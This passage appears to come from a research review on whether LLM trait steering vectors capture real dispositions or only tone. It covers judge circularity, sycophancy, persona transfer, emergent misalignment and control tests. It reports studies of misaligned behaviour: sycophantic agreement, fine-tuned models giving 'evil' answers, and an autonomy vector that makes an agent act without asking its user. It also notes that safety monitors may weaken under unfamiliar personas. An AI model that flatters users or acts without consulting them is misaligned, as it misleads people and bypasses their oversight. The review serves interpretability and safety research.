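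In the Trust Game, the strongly steered model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. The unsteered model tended to sympathise with the other player's difficulties, point to the possible gains and send more. Sending less can be compatible with forgiveness, because a person can forgive a debtor and still refuse to lend again. The punishment game is a better test, since paying to hurt someone is hard to reconcile with having forgiven them. Steering had the wrong effect there too.

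### Why the judge missed it

The judge read each answer in full, including the sum offered, and still rated the steered answers as more forgiving. This was partly because it had no unsteered answers to compare them with. An offer of $30 with a paragraph on restoring trust looks forgiving to a reader who doesn't know that the unsteered model would have sent more.

The trait definitions also encourage the mistake. Sun and Zhang describe forgiving responses as ones that "emphasize giving second chances", and their description of altruism is also about what a response emphasises. A judge that applies these descriptions will rate responses on what they emphasise. The judge did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an answer either cooperates or defects. It rated defections as unaltruistic, so its ratings rose with the rate of cooperation.

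LLM judges have similar problems in other settings. Chen, Chen and colleagues tested seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026). The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when only irrelevant features changed, but 0.319 for changing it when the substance changed. They detected when a claim became broader but mostly missed when it made a stronger commitment. For a trait like altruism, a judge could therefore miss the difference between "I might be able to help" and "I'll help".

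Model judges can also reward presentation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted with headings or lists and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, four models preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers preferred it 57% of the time on average.

### One judge at both ends

The same judge often filters the examples used to build a vector and then scores the steered answers. If it treats gentle language as generosity, its filtering adds gentleness to the vector, and it then rates the gentler steered answers as more generous. A high score therefore can't show that the vector has anything to do with generosity.

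Sun and Zhang acknowledge this risk of circularity in their own study, which used GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also used it for both. The usual defence is to compare the judge's ratings with people's. Feng and colleagues had three experts rate 200 answers without seeing the steering strengths, and the ratings from both GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.91 with the experts'. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used an easier human check, with pairs in which the judge had rated one answer below 20 and the other above 70.

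These checks don't remove the circularity, because the human raters also saw only the text. The dollar amounts in the games study avoid this problem because the judge only had to copy a number.

### Generosity without an explanation

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the Dictator Game and calculated its gift from the probabilities it assigned to different sums, so there was no explanation for a judge to rate. Their main pair of prompts differed in one word, describing the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% of its money when described as generous, 22.1% when described as selfish, and 46.4% with neither word. The contrast between the two prompts therefore probably captures selfishness more than unusual generosity.

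The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many simpler features. They looked for features that consistently differed between the two prompts, and classified some of them by the words they made more likely. Changing the features associated with strategy words, such as "split" and "minimal", substantially changed the size of the gift, while changing those associated with feeling words, such as "sad" and "exciting", had little effect. If the altruism direction were mainly an emotional tone, we would expect the opposite. But strategy words like "zero" and "equal" are nearly answers to the question of how much to give, so some of these features may represent the answer rather than a disposition behind it.

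Zhang and colleagues combined the features into a steering vector and applied it unchanged to other games. In the Trust Game, the model's average investment rose from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and steering the other way reduced it to 2.8%. The vector barely affected three reasoning puzzles that also have numerical answers, which suggests that it doesn't simply change numbers. This check is limited, because a mild preference for larger numbers might not show in a puzzle with one correct answer.

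Steering also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the Ultimatum Game. A selfless player has no reason to refuse a small offer, since refusing leaves both players with nothing, so a preference for equal splits explains this result better than altruism does.

### Choices can depend on words too

A model's choices can also depend on wording. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of themselves. Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in every round. They still cooperated 89% to 100% of the time when the researchers removed the game's name and changed the payoffs while preserving its structure. When the options became "Circle" and "Square" instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%.

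Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a direction in Llama-3-8B that could move its choice from near-certain defection to near-certain cooperation. A vector that made the word "Cooperate" more attractive would also look like a cooperative disposition in that test. They then tried the direction in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best if both go after the stag but each can safely catch a hare alone. Steering towards "cooperation" made the model choose the hare instead of the stag.

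### Larger models and agents

Steering can also change choices in larger models. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had Llama 3.3 70B choose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and an even chance of winning a larger or smaller prize. Directions trained on examples of risk-taking shifted its choices more reliably than a basic persona prompt, though more elaborate prompts narrowed the gap. Their test of altruism is harder to interpret because the model had to accept or reject an offer in the Ultimatum Game, where a selfish player would accept small offers as readily as a selfless one. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), steering along a preference direction moved the chance that a model chose a given task from about 0.05 to 0.95.

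Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, measured actions in 50 simulated assignments. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, could run code, search the web, work with files or ask the user for help. Steering with an autonomy vector cut its questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per assignment and raised its other actions from 0.30 to 2.10. Steering had no effect when Yap applied it only after the model had read the assignment and begun writing. The choice between acting and asking seems to be fixed before the model starts to write, at least in this architecture.

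The vectors didn't reliably change the traits they were named for. Vectors for five traits, including persistence and deference, mostly changed the same tendency to act without asking. The risk vector only made the model do less, without redirecting what it did, even though Yap could predict risk-taking from the model's activations about as accurately as eagerness to use tools, for which steering worked.

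### Does a sycophancy vector change advice?

A model's advice consists of words, so researchers have to separate what a reply does from how it sounds. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with 1,652 online posts. An LLM judge decided whether good advice on each post would have to challenge the writer's account. In a separate step, a judge checked whether the model's reply made that challenge without contempt.

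Olmo-3-7B-Instruct pushed back on only 16% of the posts that warranted it. Steering it away from a sycophancy persona vector raised this to 20%. The researchers then built a second direction by contrasting replies that challenged the writer with replies that didn't. Steering with this direction raised the rate to 39%, but also raised pushback on posts that didn't warrant it from 1% to 5%.

The sycophancy vector was also poor at detecting pushback. Kumar and colleagues had trained another version of the model that pushed back on 43% of the warranted posts, but the average projection of its replies on the sycophancy vector was almost unchanged. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the vector scored only 0.57 at separating replies that challenged the writer from the rest, while an impoliteness vector scored 0.98 at picking out contemptuous replies. Both vectors were made with the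 same method, which seems to have worked much better for a trait that consists of tone.

The comparison between 20% and 39% is rough because the researchers didn't match the steering strengths, and they tested the directions partly on posts that they had used to build the pushback direction. That direction came from replies by models already trained to give different advice, so the original model's own replies might not have produced one as good. The judge's labels helped both to build the direction and to score it, so the evaluation is partly circular. Judges were also unreliable elsewhere in the study, where they rated one trained model as less harmful than the original, but 159 human raters rated it as more harmful.

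### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

A vector built for another purpose can reduce sycophancy about as much as one built for it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) compared three role vectors released by Lu and colleagues (Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge) with a targeted vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. Each role vector is the difference between the model playing that role and the model as its default assistant.

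They tested the vectors on philosophical questions. The user states an opinion, and the model chooses between two answers, A and B, one of which matches that opinion. The researchers calculated

log P(answer that matches) − log P(other answer)

so a lower score means less sycophancy. Tone can't affect the result directly, because the model only has to choose a letter. The table shows how steering changed the score and, in percentage points, the share of answers that matched the user's opinion.

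| Vector | Score, Gemma 2 27B | Share, Gemma | Score, Qwen 3 32B | Share, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted at sycophancy | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three role vectors produced 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the score in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. The researchers used sycophancy questions to choose the steering strength, but not to build the role vectors. One explanation is that the vectors carry a general disposition to examine claims critically, which makes the model agree less often. In a small check, Qwen steered with the Skeptic or Judge vector still judged all 16 factual claims correctly. Eight of the claims were true, so it wasn't simply contradicting everything.

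Other explanations remain, especially for Qwen. Random vectors also reduced its sycophancy, and the effects of the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average, compared with 2.5 to 3.8 in Gemma. A score near zero means the model is undecided, so a disturbance that made it less sure of every answer would look like a fall in sycophancy. This may partly explain the Judge vector's effect on Qwen, which lowered the score by 1.70 but changed the share of matching answers by only 4.4 percentage points.

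Steering Gemma towards the Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator roles barely raised sycophancy, although it should have done so if the vectors captured a single critical disposition and its opposite. Steering towards the Scientist and Contrarian roles reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen steering away from them reduced it, so we can't reliably predict a vector's effect from the name of its role.

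The role vectors were almost perpendicular to the targeted vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. They may reduce agreement by a different route, or affect a different part of sycophancy, which may not be a single behaviour. Kelkar and colleagues also found a case in which steering changed the model's reply but not its forced-choice answer. A user wrote as the philosopher John Locke and defended the view that all knowledge comes from experience. Unsteered Gemma flattered the user and agreed, while Gemma steered with the Skeptic vector wrote that it "must respectfully disagree", but both picked the same answer in the forced choice.

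### Which traits have a behavioural criterion?

Altruism has the clearest test, because giving money away costs the giver something regardless of what the giver says. The test should include games in which the generous choice is the smaller number, so that a preference for larger numbers isn't mistaken for generosity. Autonomy is also easy to observe, since we can count how often a model acts without asking. Risk-taking involves real choices, but different gambling tasks often give conflicting results, so one task is not enough.

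We can test clearly for sycophancy when we can change the user's opinion and keep the question the same, because an answer that changes with the opinion is sycophantic. The test is less clear for personal advice, where someone first has to decide whether the user deserves pushback. Only some decisions are good evidence of forgiveness. Declining to punish someone is, but lending them money again also depends on caution and the hope of profit.

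Humour and politeness are largely matters of tone, so we can judge them from the text alone. Compassion is harder to judge because it should affect a model's recommendations as well as its tone. In the case of the brother who needs a spare room, we can compare the recommendations, but people may disagree about which one is kind.

Extraversion is even harder to test. People show it through behaviour such as seeking company, which has no obvious equivalent in a model that answers whoever writes to it. So when a judge rates a model's answer as extraverted, there is no separate choice to check that rating against.

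## Does a trait direction hold under another persona, prompt format or training stage?

Researchers usually build a trait vector from a finished chat model that answers as its default assistant, with a system prompt designed to elicit the trait. A vector that represents a disposition should still work in other settings, such as when the model plays a character or the prompt format changes. If it doesn't, it may have captured something about the original setup.

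The relationship between a model's projection on a trait direction and its behaviour should hold across personas, prompt formats and training stages. The projection itself can change. For example, a model playing a cruel character should have a lower projection on a kindness vector than one playing a nurse. If the relationship holds, the vector isn't an artefact of one template, but it could still track a general tone. A failure doesn't prove that the vector captured only style, since the model might represent the same disposition differently in different settings.

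### The same trait under different personas

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) compares trait vectors extracted from a model in its default role with vectors extracted while it played other personas. The vector for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially depending on the persona, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed the model's behaviour and in how well probes worked. The paper warns that steering and probes may both work less well as a model moves away from its default persona, which is when a safety monitor is most needed.

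An assertiveness vector could change between personas even if the model represents assertiveness the same way for each one. An assertive drill sergeant shouts, while an assertive lawyer calmly repeats the demand, so a difference in means would pick up loudness in one case and persistence in the other. Alternatively, the model may represent assertiveness differently for each character. Comparing the vectors doesn't show which explanation is right, but matching the wording of the examples across personas might.

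The default assistant is also an unusual persona from which to build a vector. Lu and colleagues' role vectors vary most along a dimension that runs from characters such as a bard or a ghost to ones such as a reviewer or a consultant. The default assistant lay only 3% of the way in from one end of this dimension, compared with 27% to 50% from the nearest end on the next nine. Almost any other character would therefore move the model in the same direction along this main dimension, away from the examples that produced the vector.

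### A preference direction that carries over

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* seems to point the other way. The researchers derived a direction from the model's choices instead of a description of a trait. They offered Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and used its choices to score how much it favoured each task. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict the score from the activation at the end of the task prompt. The weights form the direction. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores of new tasks, and 0.83 when the new tasks came from a topic missing from the training data.

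This direction tracks preferences rather than a named character trait. It is still useful here because preferences show in the model's choices, and a reply's warmth or length can't change which of two tasks the model completed.

The researchers then prompted Gemma to play six characters with different preferences: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and a sadist called Damien Kross. If the probe measured only what the default assistant would like, it should predict a character's preferences about as well as the assistant's own preferences do. The sadist's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, but with the probe's predictions at +0.24. The latter correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation, but it has the right sign. The researchers also trained a probe on each persona and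 tested it on the others. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the second persona's preferences better than the first persona's preferences did.

Steering along the default assistant's direction also worked for every character. The researchers added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, keeping its size to at most 6% of a typical activation. Going from the strongest steering against a task to the strongest steering toward it raised the model's probability of choosing that task by 0.90 on average, and by at least 0.81 for every character. With the default assistant, steering along a random direction at the same size had no effect.

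### Does the vector track obedience to the persona prompt?

The vector might instead strengthen whatever the persona prompt asks for. Some results fit this explanation. When the model wrote freely, steering made the sadist more sadistic and the contrarian more contrarian, but it didn't make the default assistant measurably more evil.

The best evidence against the idea that the vector strengthens obedience comes from pairs with one harmful and one harmless task. If it did, the sadist would lean towards the harmful task whichever task the researchers steered, but the sadist chose the harmless task when they added the vector to that one. The researchers also tried prompts with competing instructions, such as to love maths and find cheese tedious, followed by a maths problem about cheese. Changes in the probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices, although the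 prompts didn't specify which instruction should take priority.

They also moved the sadist prompt to an earlier message, and steering still shifted the chance of choosing a task from 0.10 to 0.90. This check is weaker because a model can obey an earlier message as easily as the latest one.

These results could also arise if the vector marks a task as the one to do, without representing how much the character likes it, because such a marker would steer every persona. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out every explanation of this kind, but another result makes this one less likely. In Gemma, the probe also separated true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations, although there were no tasks to choose between. When the prompt described the model as a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. This fits a direction that represents what the current character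 approves of better than one that marks which task to do.

### How both findings can be true

In the preference study, the probes for the seven personas had an average cosine similarity of 0.09, and no pair exceeded 0.31. Each probe still partly predicted the other personas' preferences, with an average correlation of about 0.44 across the 42 combinations of probe and persona.

Probes that point in different directions can give similar readings because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One probe adds them, and the other subtracts the second from the first. Their directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, but their readings have a correlation of 0.98 because the first number accounts for nearly all the variation in both. A low cosine between two personas'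 vectors therefore doesn't show that the vectors track different things. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from models with seven or eight billion parameters. It recommends comparing personas in dialogue by projecting activations onto directions fitted for the purpose, instead of relying on raw cosine similarity.

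The example explains why readings can agree, but it doesn't explain agreement in steering. Adding (1, −1) to an activation leaves the first probe's reading unchanged, so a vector from one persona could work for monitoring another persona but still steer it badly.

Both studies also found that trait directions transfer imperfectly between personas. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one character to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first character's preferences and only 0.43 with those of the character the model was playing. A monitor built this way would partly measure the wrong character's preferences. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, increasing the number of training personas from one to four raised the average correlation on an unseen persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

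Preference may also carry over across personas better than a trait like assertiveness. Every character has to favour some options over others, so a model could reuse one representation of preference for all of them, whereas assertiveness may look different in each.

### Personas trained into the weights

The preference study has conflicting results for personas fine-tuned into a model's weights rather than set temporarily by a prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the similarity baseline for all eleven fine-tuned characters, including one trained to hide malice behind helpful advice. This is further evidence against the obedience explanation, because these models had no persona prompt.

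The researchers also fine-tuned the much larger Qwen-3.5-122B to act as a sadist and found almost no transfer between personas. The default assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the assistant's. Within its own persona, each probe had a much higher correlation, 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The researchers also couldn't steer choices in this model as they had in Gemma. They suggest that smaller models may use a shared representation for different personas while larger ones use separate representations. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from other differences, such as the model's architecture and how the researchers trained the sadist. If size is the reason, though, good transfer in small models is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

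A persona may change only a model's voice. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, separately through example dialogues, a system prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused to help, while the one with a system prompt suggested turning the public against them. A persona that changes only the voice is a much easier test of whether a trait vector keeps working. The personas in the preference study were a harder test, because the researchers had measured how each one changed the model's choices.

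### From early pretraining to the finished assistant

A trait vector built after a model has learned to be an assistant might reflect that training. To see when trait vectors form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from copies of OLMo-3-7B saved during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model at this stage doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character named Alex and had the model continue sentences such as one about Alex finding a neighbour's wallet.

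The first vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have formed earlier, but the method can't detect them without coherent text that shows the trait. The evil vector was close to its full steering strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early in pretraining steered the finished assistant. This test changed the persona, format and training stage at once, because the vectors came from third-person text about Alex and the assistant was answering questions in its usual chat format. Vectors from later in pretraining generally had stronger effects.

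Assistant training weakened the vectors' effects unevenly. Training on example answers weakened only the impolite vector, which makes sense if the examples were courteous. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Most of this held in a second model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors extracted before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

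Other evidence suggests that models represent characters in stories and the assistant partly in the same way. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on third-person stories about people can transfer the characters' traits to the assistant. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main dimensions of persona in Gemma 2 27B before and after assistant training. They ran both versions on answers from the assistant-trained model, though, so some of the similarity may come from processing the same text.

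These results make it unlikely that the vectors are by-products of the chat template or of assistant training. The vectors could still capture style, since a model that learns hostile language early could keep it through every later stage. The evil and impolite vectors also moved in parallel during pretraining, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the two may be intertwined, even though evil is defined by conduct and impoliteness by tone.

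Vectors extracted for the same trait can also represent different things at different stages of training. Among the evil texts that OLMo-3 wrote for extraction, sadism became more common early in pretraining, so the vectors from an early checkpoint and the final one averaged over different mixtures of evil behavior.

### Descriptions, dialogues and stories

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested whether the form of the examples affects the vector. They built three evil vectors from the fully pretrained OLMo-3: one from descriptions of Alex, one from dialogues in which Alex speaks next, and one from short stories. The table shows how many points steering with each vector added to the judge's 100-point evil score for each kind of text. Without steering, the scores were below 2.

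| Source of the vector | Steering descriptions | Steering dialogues | Steering stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

All nine effects were statistically significant except the dialogue vector's effect on stories. The kind of text being steered mattered more than the source of the vector, and the story vector steered dialogues better than the dialogue vector did.

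The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines below 0.5. The judge didn't cause this difference, because when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model and kept the format fixed, the old and new vectors had cosines of 0.93 or more.

Suppose each vector is the sum of a part that all three formats share and a part specific to its format, with all these parts perpendicular to each other. If the cosine between any two vectors is 0.46, the shared part accounts for 46% of each vector's squared length and the format-specific part for 54%. The format-specific part could be style or a different kind of evil. In OLMo-3, steering with the description vector produced more characters who lash out when challenged, while the dialogue vector produced more who justify harm with ideals and almost no sadists. In Apertus, the dialogue vector made sadism more common,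 so the same format can bring out different kinds of evil in different models.

In the simple model above, an average of the three vectors would have a cosine of about 0.85 with the shared part. The researchers built a vector from the pooled examples, but it steered only about as well as the description vector. Descriptions may have dominated the pool, since 72% of them passed the judge's filter, compared with 28% of stories and 14% of dialogues. Giving each format equal weight would be a better test. Even then, the shared part could include a hostile tone common to all three formats.

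### Paraphrases and random tokens

The smallest change of setting is to reword the question or add something meaningless to it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* on models that had developed emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

Their first experiments showed that such models depend heavily on format. When they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content, the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning fell by 52.5% on average. Format also affected the misalignment direction, which they computed as a difference in means from each fine-tuned model's activations. In Qwen2.5-32B, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction from the same advice written as code.

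Removing a misalignment direction taken from a different training format could make a model more misaligned. After training on bad medical advice, OLMo-3.1-32B gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this rate to 1.3%, but removing a direction extracted from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

For the rewording test, the researchers appended random tokens to eight questions, sampled 30 answers to each version and had a judge score how evil the answers were. They also tried 100 paraphrases. Across the random tokens, the average score varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Some of that variation is probably chance. If a quarter of answers scored 100 and the rest 0, averages of 30 answers would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the highest and lowest of 200 such averages would typically differ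 by about 40.

The researchers then tested three possible predictors of the changes. The first was the distance between a question's activation and the average training example. This distance had predicted evil answers well across different questions, with an average correlation of −0.73, but it failed for changes in wording. The second was the misalignment direction. The third was a new direction, fitted by regression to predict how evil the fine-tuned model's answers to 822 other prompts would be. The table gives correlations with the evil score, calculated after grouping similar readings to reduce noise.

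| Model and training data | Change | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Random tokens | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Random tokens | 0.69 | 0.75 |
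| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction did better in every row, although its correlations for paraphrases were modest. It had an advantage because it was fitted to graded scores of the behaviour it had to predict, whereas a difference in means uses only the averages of two groups.

Li and colleagues didn't include persona vectors among the predictors. An evil persona vector is also a difference in means, so it may have the same weakness. But it comes from a model following instructions to be evil, not one fine-tuned on bad data, and averaging over five wordings of those instructions could make it less sensitive to phrasing. Since the fine-tuned models are public, researchers could test this by projecting the answers to each reworded question onto the persona vector and checking whether the projection rises and falls with the evil score.

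## Which tests can separate a disposition from its style?

Researchers need several tests to show that a trait direction captures a disposition, because each test rules out a different rival explanation. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort, since a vector that fails them isn't worth testing further.

### Extracting the vector again

The easiest test is to repeat the extraction with freshly generated answers and calculate the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. Vectors for the same trait should point in nearly the same direction, and each should be closer to the others than to vectors for similar traits. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues checked both conditions for six occupations, some chosen because they were alike. Every vector was closest to the average for its own occupation. The vectors for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were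 about 50 degrees apart in Qwen2.5-7B and 37 degrees apart in Llama-3.1-8B.

The test means little unless the answers vary between runs. When the researchers turned off randomness, the copies had cosines of at least 0.995 because the models wrote nearly the same answers each time.

If averages from two separate batches of answers give similar vectors, the direction isn't an accident of one batch, but it could still represent tone or fail to steer the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* linked better steering to agreement between individual example pairs, which agreement between averages doesn't guarantee. For example, if each pair's difference has a cosine of only 0.3 with the average direction and the rest is unrelated noise, two averages of 90 such differences would still have a cosine of about 0.90 with each other.

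### Steering with control directions

The next step is to compare the vector's steering effect with that of control directions, and a single random direction is not enough. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one steering strength and 7.8 at a higher one.

Two vectors of the same length can also disturb a model by different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore adjusted the dose of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. They tested a vector for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, which shifted the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on a log scale. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds:

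| Control direction | Effect that 5% of controls exceeded | Controls that beat the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random, within the eight dimensions where activations vary most | 3.84 | 0 |
| Rebuilt from the same example pairs after randomly swapping the two sides | 4.12 | 4 |

The vector clearly beat the random directions but failed the researchers' strict threshold against control vectors built by randomly swapping the sides of the pairs. That failure is hard to interpret because many of these controls were close to the original vector. A quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with it, and the four that beat it all had cosines above 0.8. If most pairs differ along the same line, a vector built from swapped pairs still lies near that line, pointing one way or the other. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely each control aligns with the vector under test.

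Averaging over such controls can also mislead, because controls that point in opposite directions cancel out. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that its steering vectors had an average effect of 0.124, while random, shuffled and disruption-matched controls all averaged close to zero. The vectors had a larger effect than nearly all random directions of the same length in 72.5% of the settings, which is less impressive than the averages suggest.

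Beating random directions doesn't show that a vector captures kindness, because a vector for a warm tone would beat them too. The most relevant controls for a kindness vector are directions for warmth, formality and length. Comparing a vector with other meaningful directions can change the conclusion. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a task vector had an effect of 0.544 in a Qwen model, against 0.175 for a random direction, but three structured directions not specific to the task had larger effects, of 0.612 to 0.665. In a Llama model, the task vector had an effect of 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085.

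The style controls also need variety. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) first represented style with one contrast between formal and casual writing, which made style look artificially uniform across subjects. It then switched to twelve contrasts, including terse versus florid writing.

If a warmth vector raises a model's donations as much as the kindness vector does, the donations aren't good evidence that the kindness vector captures anything more than warmth.

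### Crossing the advice with the wording

The balanced set of answers that would keep tone out of a kindness vector can also be used to test such a vector. For the woman whose brother needs her spare room, the set contains kind and callous advice, each in both gentle and harsh words. Matched contrast pairs could also keep length and topic equal.

One test would use kind and callous answers, each written in both gentle and harsh wording. Researchers would build the vector from the difference between the kind and callous answers in gentle wording, so that the wording cancels, and then project the harshly worded answers onto it. If the vector captures kindness, the kind answers should still have higher projections than the callous ones.

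The numbers in this table are invented. Each activation has only two numbers, and the projections follow from them.

| Answer | Average activation | Projection on the ordinary vector | Projection on the vector from gentle answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, gentle | (5, 4) | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Kind, harsh | (4, 0) | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Callous, gentle | (1, 3) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Callous, harsh | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.7 |

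Subtracting the callous, harsh average from the kind, gentle one gives the ordinary vector, (4, 5). Callous advice in gentle words projects higher on it than kind advice in harsh words. The vector from gentle answers alone is (5, 4) − (1, 3) = (4, 1), and both groups of kind answers project higher on it than both groups of callous ones. The gap between kind and callous is 4.1 for gentle answers and 3.2 for harsh ones, so about three quarters of the gap remains when the wording changes. A vector that worked only for gentle answers would show almost no gap for harsh ones.

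Researchers should also run the test the other way round, because the result may not be symmetrical. In the invented example, a vector built from the harsh answers separates the gentle answers (a gap of 4.1) better than the harsh ones (3.2).

A pass shows that the vector tracks something besides gentle wording. The vector could still be tracking the particular recommendation, such as words about taking someone in, so the researchers need to repeat the test with dilemmas in which kindness calls for a different action. The test also doesn't show whether the model uses the direction when it makes a decision, because it only involves reading the model's activations.

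### Changing the encoding

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors depend on an answer's encoding, the form in which it appears, such as a letter, a number or a sentence. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters had to judge whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, and answer with a letter.

The researchers built steering vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now stands for expected, a vector that represents the judgement "expected" should push the model towards A, while one that represents the old answer letter should still push it towards C.

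Steering mostly raised the models' preference for the old letters. With the original labels, it shifted their preference by 4.63 on a log scale. Under the five other assignments, the preference for the old letters rose by 3.00 to 4.13, while the preference for the intended meaning changed by −0.97 to 2.18. A researcher who used only the original labels would have seen a large effect and credited it to the judgement.

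On another dataset of moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letters. On a logic dataset they followed the letters overall, but Qwen's followed the meaning. Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores and open-ended answers could support different conclusions about the same vector.

If a kindness vector built from multiple-choice answers captures a disposition, it should still work when the options are reordered, when the model writes a sentence instead, and when it answers with a sum of money. A vector that passes these tests doesn't depend on one answer format, but it may still track tone if the formats allow it, since a short letter and a long essay can be equally warm.

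### Projecting out style

Another test is to remove a style direction from the trait vector and steer with what is left, as Kocielnik and colleagues did with the shortcuts in their risk-taking vectors. If the effect remains, the removed style wasn't producing it.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that makes models write analogies. At high strengths, the models got stuck repeating the word "Imagine". Removing the directions for "Imagine" and similar words shortened the vector by only 1% to 5% but cut the looping by 75% to 92%. The shortened vector still produced analogies.

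Removing a style from the vector doesn't always remove it from the output. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studied vectors for one behaviour that also produced another. It removed the second behaviour's direction from the first behaviour's vector at every layer, but steering with the remainder still produced both. Later processing in the model can apparently link two behaviours even when their directions don't overlap. Researchers should therefore check the tone of the steered answers after projecting out warmth.

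### Removing the direction from the model

Successful steering doesn't show that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the direction. For example, adding a vector could make a model more generous through a mechanism that doesn't affect how much it gives without steering.

To test for natural dependence, researchers take an unsteered model and subtract the part of each activation that lies along the direction:

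h → h − (h · v̂) v̂

Researchers can remove a trait direction from a model and look for a change in the behaviour that the direction is supposed to explain. For kindness, they might compare how much more the model gives to someone in need than to someone who is comfortable, with and without the direction. If the model relies on the direction, that difference should shrink when it is removed. Removing random directions provides the baseline.

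Sometimes the model's activations have a large component along the direction in every situation, and setting it to zero disrupts the model. Researchers can then set it to its average value instead.

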